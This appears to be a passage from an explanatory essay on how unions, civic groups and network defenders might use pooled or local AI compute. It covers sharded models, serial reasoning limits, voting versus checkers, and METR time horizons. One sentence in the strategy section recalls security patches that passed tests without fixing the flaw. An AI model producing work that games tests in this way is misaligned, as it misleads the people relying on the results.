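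If the government only slows the internet, the organiser may still be able to use a remote replica, because a question and its answer are often only a few kilobytes of text. A sharded model, by comparison, has to send about 13 KB between machines for every token. If the government cuts the internet completely, the organiser can't reach any remote pool. A model already stored on a laptop would still work, and several computers in the same building could share a larger one over a local network, where delays are short. The group has to download the software and the model before the shutdown.

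Some civic groups are experimenting with this kind of sharing. Belshaw and Watson (2026), in *FIELD STATION experiment #001, revised*, planned an online session for September 2026 in which participants would split one model across their computers using the program SwarmLLM. They had first planned to use the cooperative co/core, but wanted something a group could experience together. They don't expect the laptops to match a data centre. Ten laptops with delays of 15 milliseconds between them could generate at most about 7 tokens per second, which might be fine for a discussion but frustrating in an emergency.

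Network defence includes short and long tasks. Labelling an alert as harmless or suspicious takes only a token or two, so a sharded model could do it in a few trips around the ring. The bottleneck would be sending the alert data between computers. With the 30-billion-parameter model in Chen and colleagues' test, a 1,000-token alert becomes 13 MB of data, so a 100-megabit connection could handle only about one alert per second. A single graphics card that reads 5,000 tokens per second could label five alerts per second, or fifty with ten replicas.

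Investigating an intrusion requires a model to generate much more text. If an agent needs 10,000 tokens to examine logs, test explanations and recommend what to disconnect, a replica running at 50 tokens per second finishes in just over three minutes. Eight distant machines sharing a model would need more than two hours, while the attacker could be using a fast model in a data centre. Other organisations could lend the defenders their replicas, but an attack may block the defenders' internet connection or force engineers to disconnect it. The defenders therefore need at least one adequate model on their own premises, on a machine that the attacker can't easily reach from the rest of the network.

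## One long chain of reasoning

The security engineer's agent needed 10,000 tokens to investigate an intrusion, and some problems take far more. Suppose an employer has made a pay offer and the workers' union wants a model to plan its reply. The model considers a counter-offer, predicts the employer's likely response, decides what the union should do then, and continues for several rounds. It can't plan round four until it has finished round three. If the whole plan takes 100,000 tokens (about 75,000 words), the time depends only on how fast one machine can write a single answer.

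| Speed of one answer | Example | Time for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens per second | A 27-billion-parameter model near its limit on an RTX 5090 | 17 minutes |
| 50 tokens per second | A typical replica | 33 minutes |
| 5 tokens per second | Two distant machines sharing a model | 5.6 hours |
| 2.4 tokens per second | A 27-billion-parameter model on a desktop processor | 12 hours |
| 1.25 tokens per second | Eight distant machines sharing a model | 22 hours |

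A thousand idle computers wouldn't shorten any of these times. One good machine can run the whole chain, so a pool is useful to the union mainly for borrowing that machine.

Long chains also slow down as they grow, because the chip has to read the parameters and the growing KV cache for every token. With a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B, the parameters take up about 4 GB, and the cache reaches about 13 GB after 100,000 tokens. The speed limit on an RTX 5090 therefore falls from about 450 tokens per second at the start to about 105 at the end. The whole chain takes at least ten minutes, whereas it would take less than four at the starting speed. By the end, the parameters and cache together no longer fit on a 16 GB card.

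### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Models write their tokens in order whatever the problem, so a long chain of reasoning doesn't prove that the problem has to be solved in order. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (July 2025) that many problems do have to be solved that way. They hypothesize that more parallel computing isn't enough for important kinds of reasoning, decision making and simulation, which also need more steps in sequence.

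Sudoku illustrates why a long chain of reasoning is hard to split. Several people could fill in different blanks of an easy puzzle without consulting each other, but in a hard puzzle each blank depends on the others. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total computing as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the stack.

Formally, a problem is parallel if, as it gets bigger, the number of steps in sequence grows very slowly, like a power of the logarithm of its size, while the number of processors grows no faster than a power of its size. Adding a list of numbers is parallel. Half a million processors can add a million numbers in 20 rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. Liu and colleagues call any problem that doesn't meet this definition inherently serial.

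One likely example is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight rules determine the next row from the current one. Finding the state of a cell in the millionth row probably requires working through most of the earlier rows in order.

"Probably" is necessary because Liu and colleagues rely on the unproved assumption that some problems solvable in polynomial time can't be efficiently parallelised. A problem is solvable in polynomial time if the time needed grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. Most experts believe the assumption is true.

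On that assumption, Liu and colleagues prove that certain artificial decision problems are inherently serial, even when a nearly optimal decision is enough. They also prove that diffusion models can solve only problems that need very few steps in sequence, even though these models make images by removing noise in many steps. It remains a hypothesis that maths questions and realistic decisions are inherently serial too.

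The theory also helps explain why models write out their reasoning. A language model performs a fixed number of steps in sequence for each token, however hard the question is. Writing down an intermediate result lets the model use it for the next token, so a longer chain gives it more steps.

The limits of the theory matter to the union as much as the theory itself. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it covers the hardest cases of a problem, and that a parallel method might handle most cases people meet in practice. An approximate answer that machines can find in parallel may also be good enough. The theory describes how the number of steps grows with the size of a problem, so it can't determine how many steps a particular pay negotiation needs.

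Extra machines can also replace some steps with guesses. If the employer has three plausible replies in each round, three rounds make 27 possible sequences, and 27 machines could plan for all of them at once. Ten rounds would take 59,049 machines. Liu and colleagues describe the same exponential growth when machines guess a whole sequence of events and then check it. A pool can therefore plan for every plausible sequence only a few rounds ahead.

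### Voting and checking

Idle machines can instead each attempt the whole problem, as long as there is a way to choose among their answers. Majority voting picks the most common final answer. Best-of-N selection generates *N* answers and keeps the one that a checker rates highest. The checker might be a set of software tests, a proof language such as Lean, or another model.

The table compares voting to a perfect checker on a question with two possible answers. It assumes that attempts are statistically independent, and the checker columns use the formula for repeated runs from the search for security flaws.

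| Chance that one attempt is right | Vote of 11 | Vote of 101 | Checker, 11 attempts | Checker, 101 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 43% | 99.4% |

Voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to win, whether or not that answer is right. The right answer can win with far fewer than half the votes if the wrong votes are spread across many other answers. If a perfect checker picks the answer instead of a vote, only one attempt has to be correct.

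An unreliable checker is much less useful. If 1% of attempts are right, and the checker accepts all of those and 5% of the wrong ones, only about one in six accepted answers is right. Making more attempts doesn't change that proportion.

Even a perfect checker can find a right answer only if at least one of the attempts is right. According to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), once repeated attempts have solved the easy problems, each further problem often takes exponentially more computing, so in practice progress levels off.

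### Experiments with opposite results

Several groups have compared long chains with many attempts using the same number of tokens, and they disagree about which is better.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could carry out a simple plan for a long time. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then saw words over many turns and had to give a running total of their numbers. Even models that were nearly perfect on the first turn soon made mistakes. Qwen3-32B had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

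In the next test, Gemma3 12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, either wrote out its working or gave many direct answers and voted on them. Both methods used about the same number of tokens. Voting improved the results slightly, but far less than writing out the working did.

The job could still be divided if the whole list of words were available at the start. Ten machines could each add up a tenth of the list, and one machine could combine the totals. Sinha and colleagues note that a related test, which gives all the words at once, is parallelisable in theory. Voting didn't divide the sum, because every attempt repeated the same work.

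In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found the opposite on maths problems. They tested three small reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Whenever a model was about to stop thinking, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average chain grew from 385 tokens to 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, voting among separate attempts was around 22% more accurate than forcing the model to continue, and about 47% more accurate than forcing every chain to an exact length.

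*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) then found that models usually did better when they saw their earlier attempts and tried to improve on them than when they made separate attempts and took a vote. The paper tested five open-weight models on two years of AIME maths problems and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Each model made three, six or nine attempts of up to 4,096 tokens. Sequential attempts beat separate ones in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest gap was with Qwen3-235B on AIME 2025, where six sequential attempts scored 76.7% and six separate ones scored 30.0%.

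The limit of 4,096 tokens may explain much of that gap. If a problem takes 10,000 tokens to solve, no separate attempt can finish, but a sequential attempt can continue from the previous one. Qwen3-235B's results fit this explanation. On AIME 2024, its voting score fell from 43.3% with three separate attempts to 40.0% with nine. On the science questions, the sequential advantage was often only a point or two.

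The 95.6% figure is also less certain than it looks. For GPT-OSS-120B with six attempts on AIME 2024, the sequential method scores 66.7% in the paper's main results but at most 56.7% in a more detailed comparison, which would only tie with voting.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from different definitions of an attempt and of thinking longer. Gemma's votes came from direct answers with no written working, so each attempt was too short for the task. The 4,096-token limit probably cut off many of Sharma and Chopra's separate attempts. Ghosal and colleagues let each attempt finish normally. On the problems that took 385 tokens on average, 16,000 tokens were enough for about 41 complete attempts. They produced their long chains by making a model continue after it was ready to answer.

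Training probably matters as well. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Aggarwal and Welleck, who used reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason for a requested length. On maths tests of varying difficulty, the model's longer chains beat voting with the same number of tokens. A model trained to use a long chain may therefore benefit more from it than a model that is kept going by adding the word "Wait".

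The type of task matters too. A maths problem has one exact answer, so correct attempts agree, while incorrect ones can differ from each other. In a running total, one early mistake can make every later figure wrong, and a model that doesn't write out its working often makes such mistakes.

These experiments compare results for the same number of tokens, but on a pool, tokens are plentiful and time matters more. On 41 machines, 41 short attempts finish in about the time of one. *UniT* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for image tasks, where refining one image step by step gave better results than choosing among separate images but took longer. A less efficient method might be worth using on a pool to get an answer sooner, as long as each attempt is long enough to solve the problem.

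### Newer models

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models on more kinds of work. It gave five low-cost models 350 tasks and compared them with Claude Opus 5.5, which answered once.

The clearest result was in programming, where each problem came with a few public examples of correct input and output. The five models tried 100 problems each, for a total of 500 cases, and single attempts solved 419. When each model wrote three programs per problem, at least one was right in 457 cases. Choosing the program that passed the most public examples gave 453 correct answers, while asking each model to judge its own programs gave only 376. Keeping the first available program whenever the judge failed to make a usable choice would have added 61 correct answers.

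In maths, where the models had no examples to check against, judging and voting did about equally well, with 186 and 182 correct answers from the same 292 sets of attempts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the five models, solved 46 of 60 problems in one attempt and 52 with three attempts and a judge. When it criticised and revised its own answer instead, it solved 48, at a little over half the cost of using three attempts and a judge. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 in one attempt, more than DeepSeek solved with either method. The test is too small to show whether revision or repeated attempts work better for current models.

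When models drafted two or four plans for tasks that involved working in apps, then chose one and carried it out, their average success rate fell by more than four percentage points. This isn't good evidence against comparing plans, because some models rarely got through the planning stages. MiniMax M2.5 failed during planning in 159 of 160 tasks. Still, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 148 of the 160 tasks in one attempt, while no cheaper model completed more than 82.

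Some actions in an app also can't be undone. An agent can't take back an email the way a programmer can throw away a bad draft. The union has the same difficulty, because it can compare a hundred possible offers in private but can't send them all and keep the one that works.

### Long agent runs

An agent run is also a serial chain, because each action depends on the result of the last. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27 hours is the time a person would need, and the agent may finish much sooner.

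Sinha and colleagues describe why length makes success less likely. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p* and can't correct mistakes, the number of steps it has a 50% chance of completing is:

number of steps = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

If each step independently has a 99% chance of being correct, a chain of about 69 steps has a 50% chance of containing no errors. At 99.9%, the chain can be about 693 steps long, so a small improvement in the model can allow a much longer chain.

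The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how much longer an agent's tasks can be if it is run repeatedly. Suppose the chance of success halves for every additional 27 hours a task would take a human, and a perfect checker can recognise a successful run.

| Length of task in human time | Chance that one run succeeds | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | 50% | 5 |
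| 54 hours | 25% | 11 |
| 108 hours | 6% | 47 |
| 270 hours | 0.1% | About 3,100 |

Real success rates probably fall more gradually, because some long tasks are easy for a model and agents can correct some of their mistakes. Even so, a pool needs little computing to repeat a task twice as long as the model's horizon, but thousands of runs for one ten times as long. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, new models would have a horizon ten times as long in about a year. Anyone who can't get such a model would need a very large number of machines to make up for it.

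The exact horizons are less certain than their doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) changed how METR's analysis handles human completion times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

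Equal percentage increases in the length of tasks AI can do also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Ordinary work may be harder than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths estimated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For an 80% chance of success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, though these ratios are rough because the definitions of a task may differ. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met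 the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Strategy, negotiation and legal argument

Proofs and code are the countervailing uses that gain most from many attempts. If volunteers try to prove that a voting system counts every ballot, Lean can reject any proof with a faulty step. If they search for a program that reproduces a benefits agency's calculations, they can test each candidate on past cases. These checks can miss errors, as they did with the security patches that passed tests without fixing the flaw, but they discard most failures without anyone having to review them.

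The union has nothing similar. It won't find out whether a plan works until the employer responds, and even then it won't know whether another plan would have done better. It could ask a second model to play the employer and keep the plan that gets the best deal. But with enough attempts, the union may end up with a plan that exploits the model's mistakes in imitating the employer and fails with the real one.

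Voting has another drawback in a contest, because it picks the most common plan, which is also the easiest to predict. If the union picks the most common of a thousand plans from a public model, the employer can run the same model and expect the same result.

Software can check some parts of a legal argument, such as whether a cited case exists and contains the quoted words, but it can't reliably tell which of two sound arguments will persuade a judge. If a pool of computers writes a hundred ten-page drafts, a lawyer who reads each page in two minutes needs more than 33 hours to choose among them.

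Models aren't yet a good substitute for that lawyer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Legal arguments differ from philosophical ones, but judging either requires weighing reasons without an answer key.

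The lack of a checker also affects training, because reinforcement learning works best when software can score the model's attempts. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found faster recent progress mainly in programming and maths, where answers are easy to verify, and cautioned that other work may not have sped up as much. So in strategy and negotiation, it is hard to choose the best of many attempts, and each attempt may also be worse.

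A pool can still help with the parts of strategy that can be divided. Volunteers' machines could search old agreements for terms the employer has accepted before, look for weaknesses in a draft plan, or prepare for different replies. A person or a single model then has to combine the results into one plan.

### When speed decides

Tensor parallelism works well inside a data centre, so large providers can use it to speed up a single chain in a way that scattered owners can't. Eight A100s together can read a model's parameters up to eight times as fast as one, which would raise the limit for a small model from 145 tokens per second to about 1,160. The actual gain is smaller because the GPUs have to exchange results.

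Specialised hardware can go further. Liu and colleagues call for more investment in machines designed for serial work, such as the Cerebras CS-3. The CS-3 is built around a single chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, with very fast memory on the chip, and few volunteers will ever own one.

Suppose the employer can run a model at 1,000 tokens per second. It could finish a 100,000-token plan in 100 seconds and make 36 in an hour, each improving on the last. In the same hour, the union could make three plans at 100 tokens per second, but wouldn't finish one at 5 tokens per second.

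If the union has a week to reply, even the slowest of these machines could write three million tokens, enough for 30 such plans one after another. The employer could write far more, but after 30 revisions the union might gain little from a faster machine. Many legal appeals, public consultations and pay talks also allow weeks to respond. Speed matters much more during a cyberattack, or in a negotiation where AI agents on both sides reply within minutes.

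The union could also rent a fast service instead of relying on its own hardware. If the employer uses the same service, neither side has a speed advantage. But the union would have to send its strategy to the provider, and the provider could refuse its business or reserve the fastest systems for other customers.

Planning ahead partly makes up for slow hardware. At 5 tokens per second, 27 machines could each write a 20,000-token plan for one of the 27 likely sequences in just over an hour. When the employer replies, the union could take the closest plan and spend 2,000 tokens adapting it, which takes less than seven minutes. If none of the plans covers what the employer does, the union has to start a new chain at 5 tokens per second.
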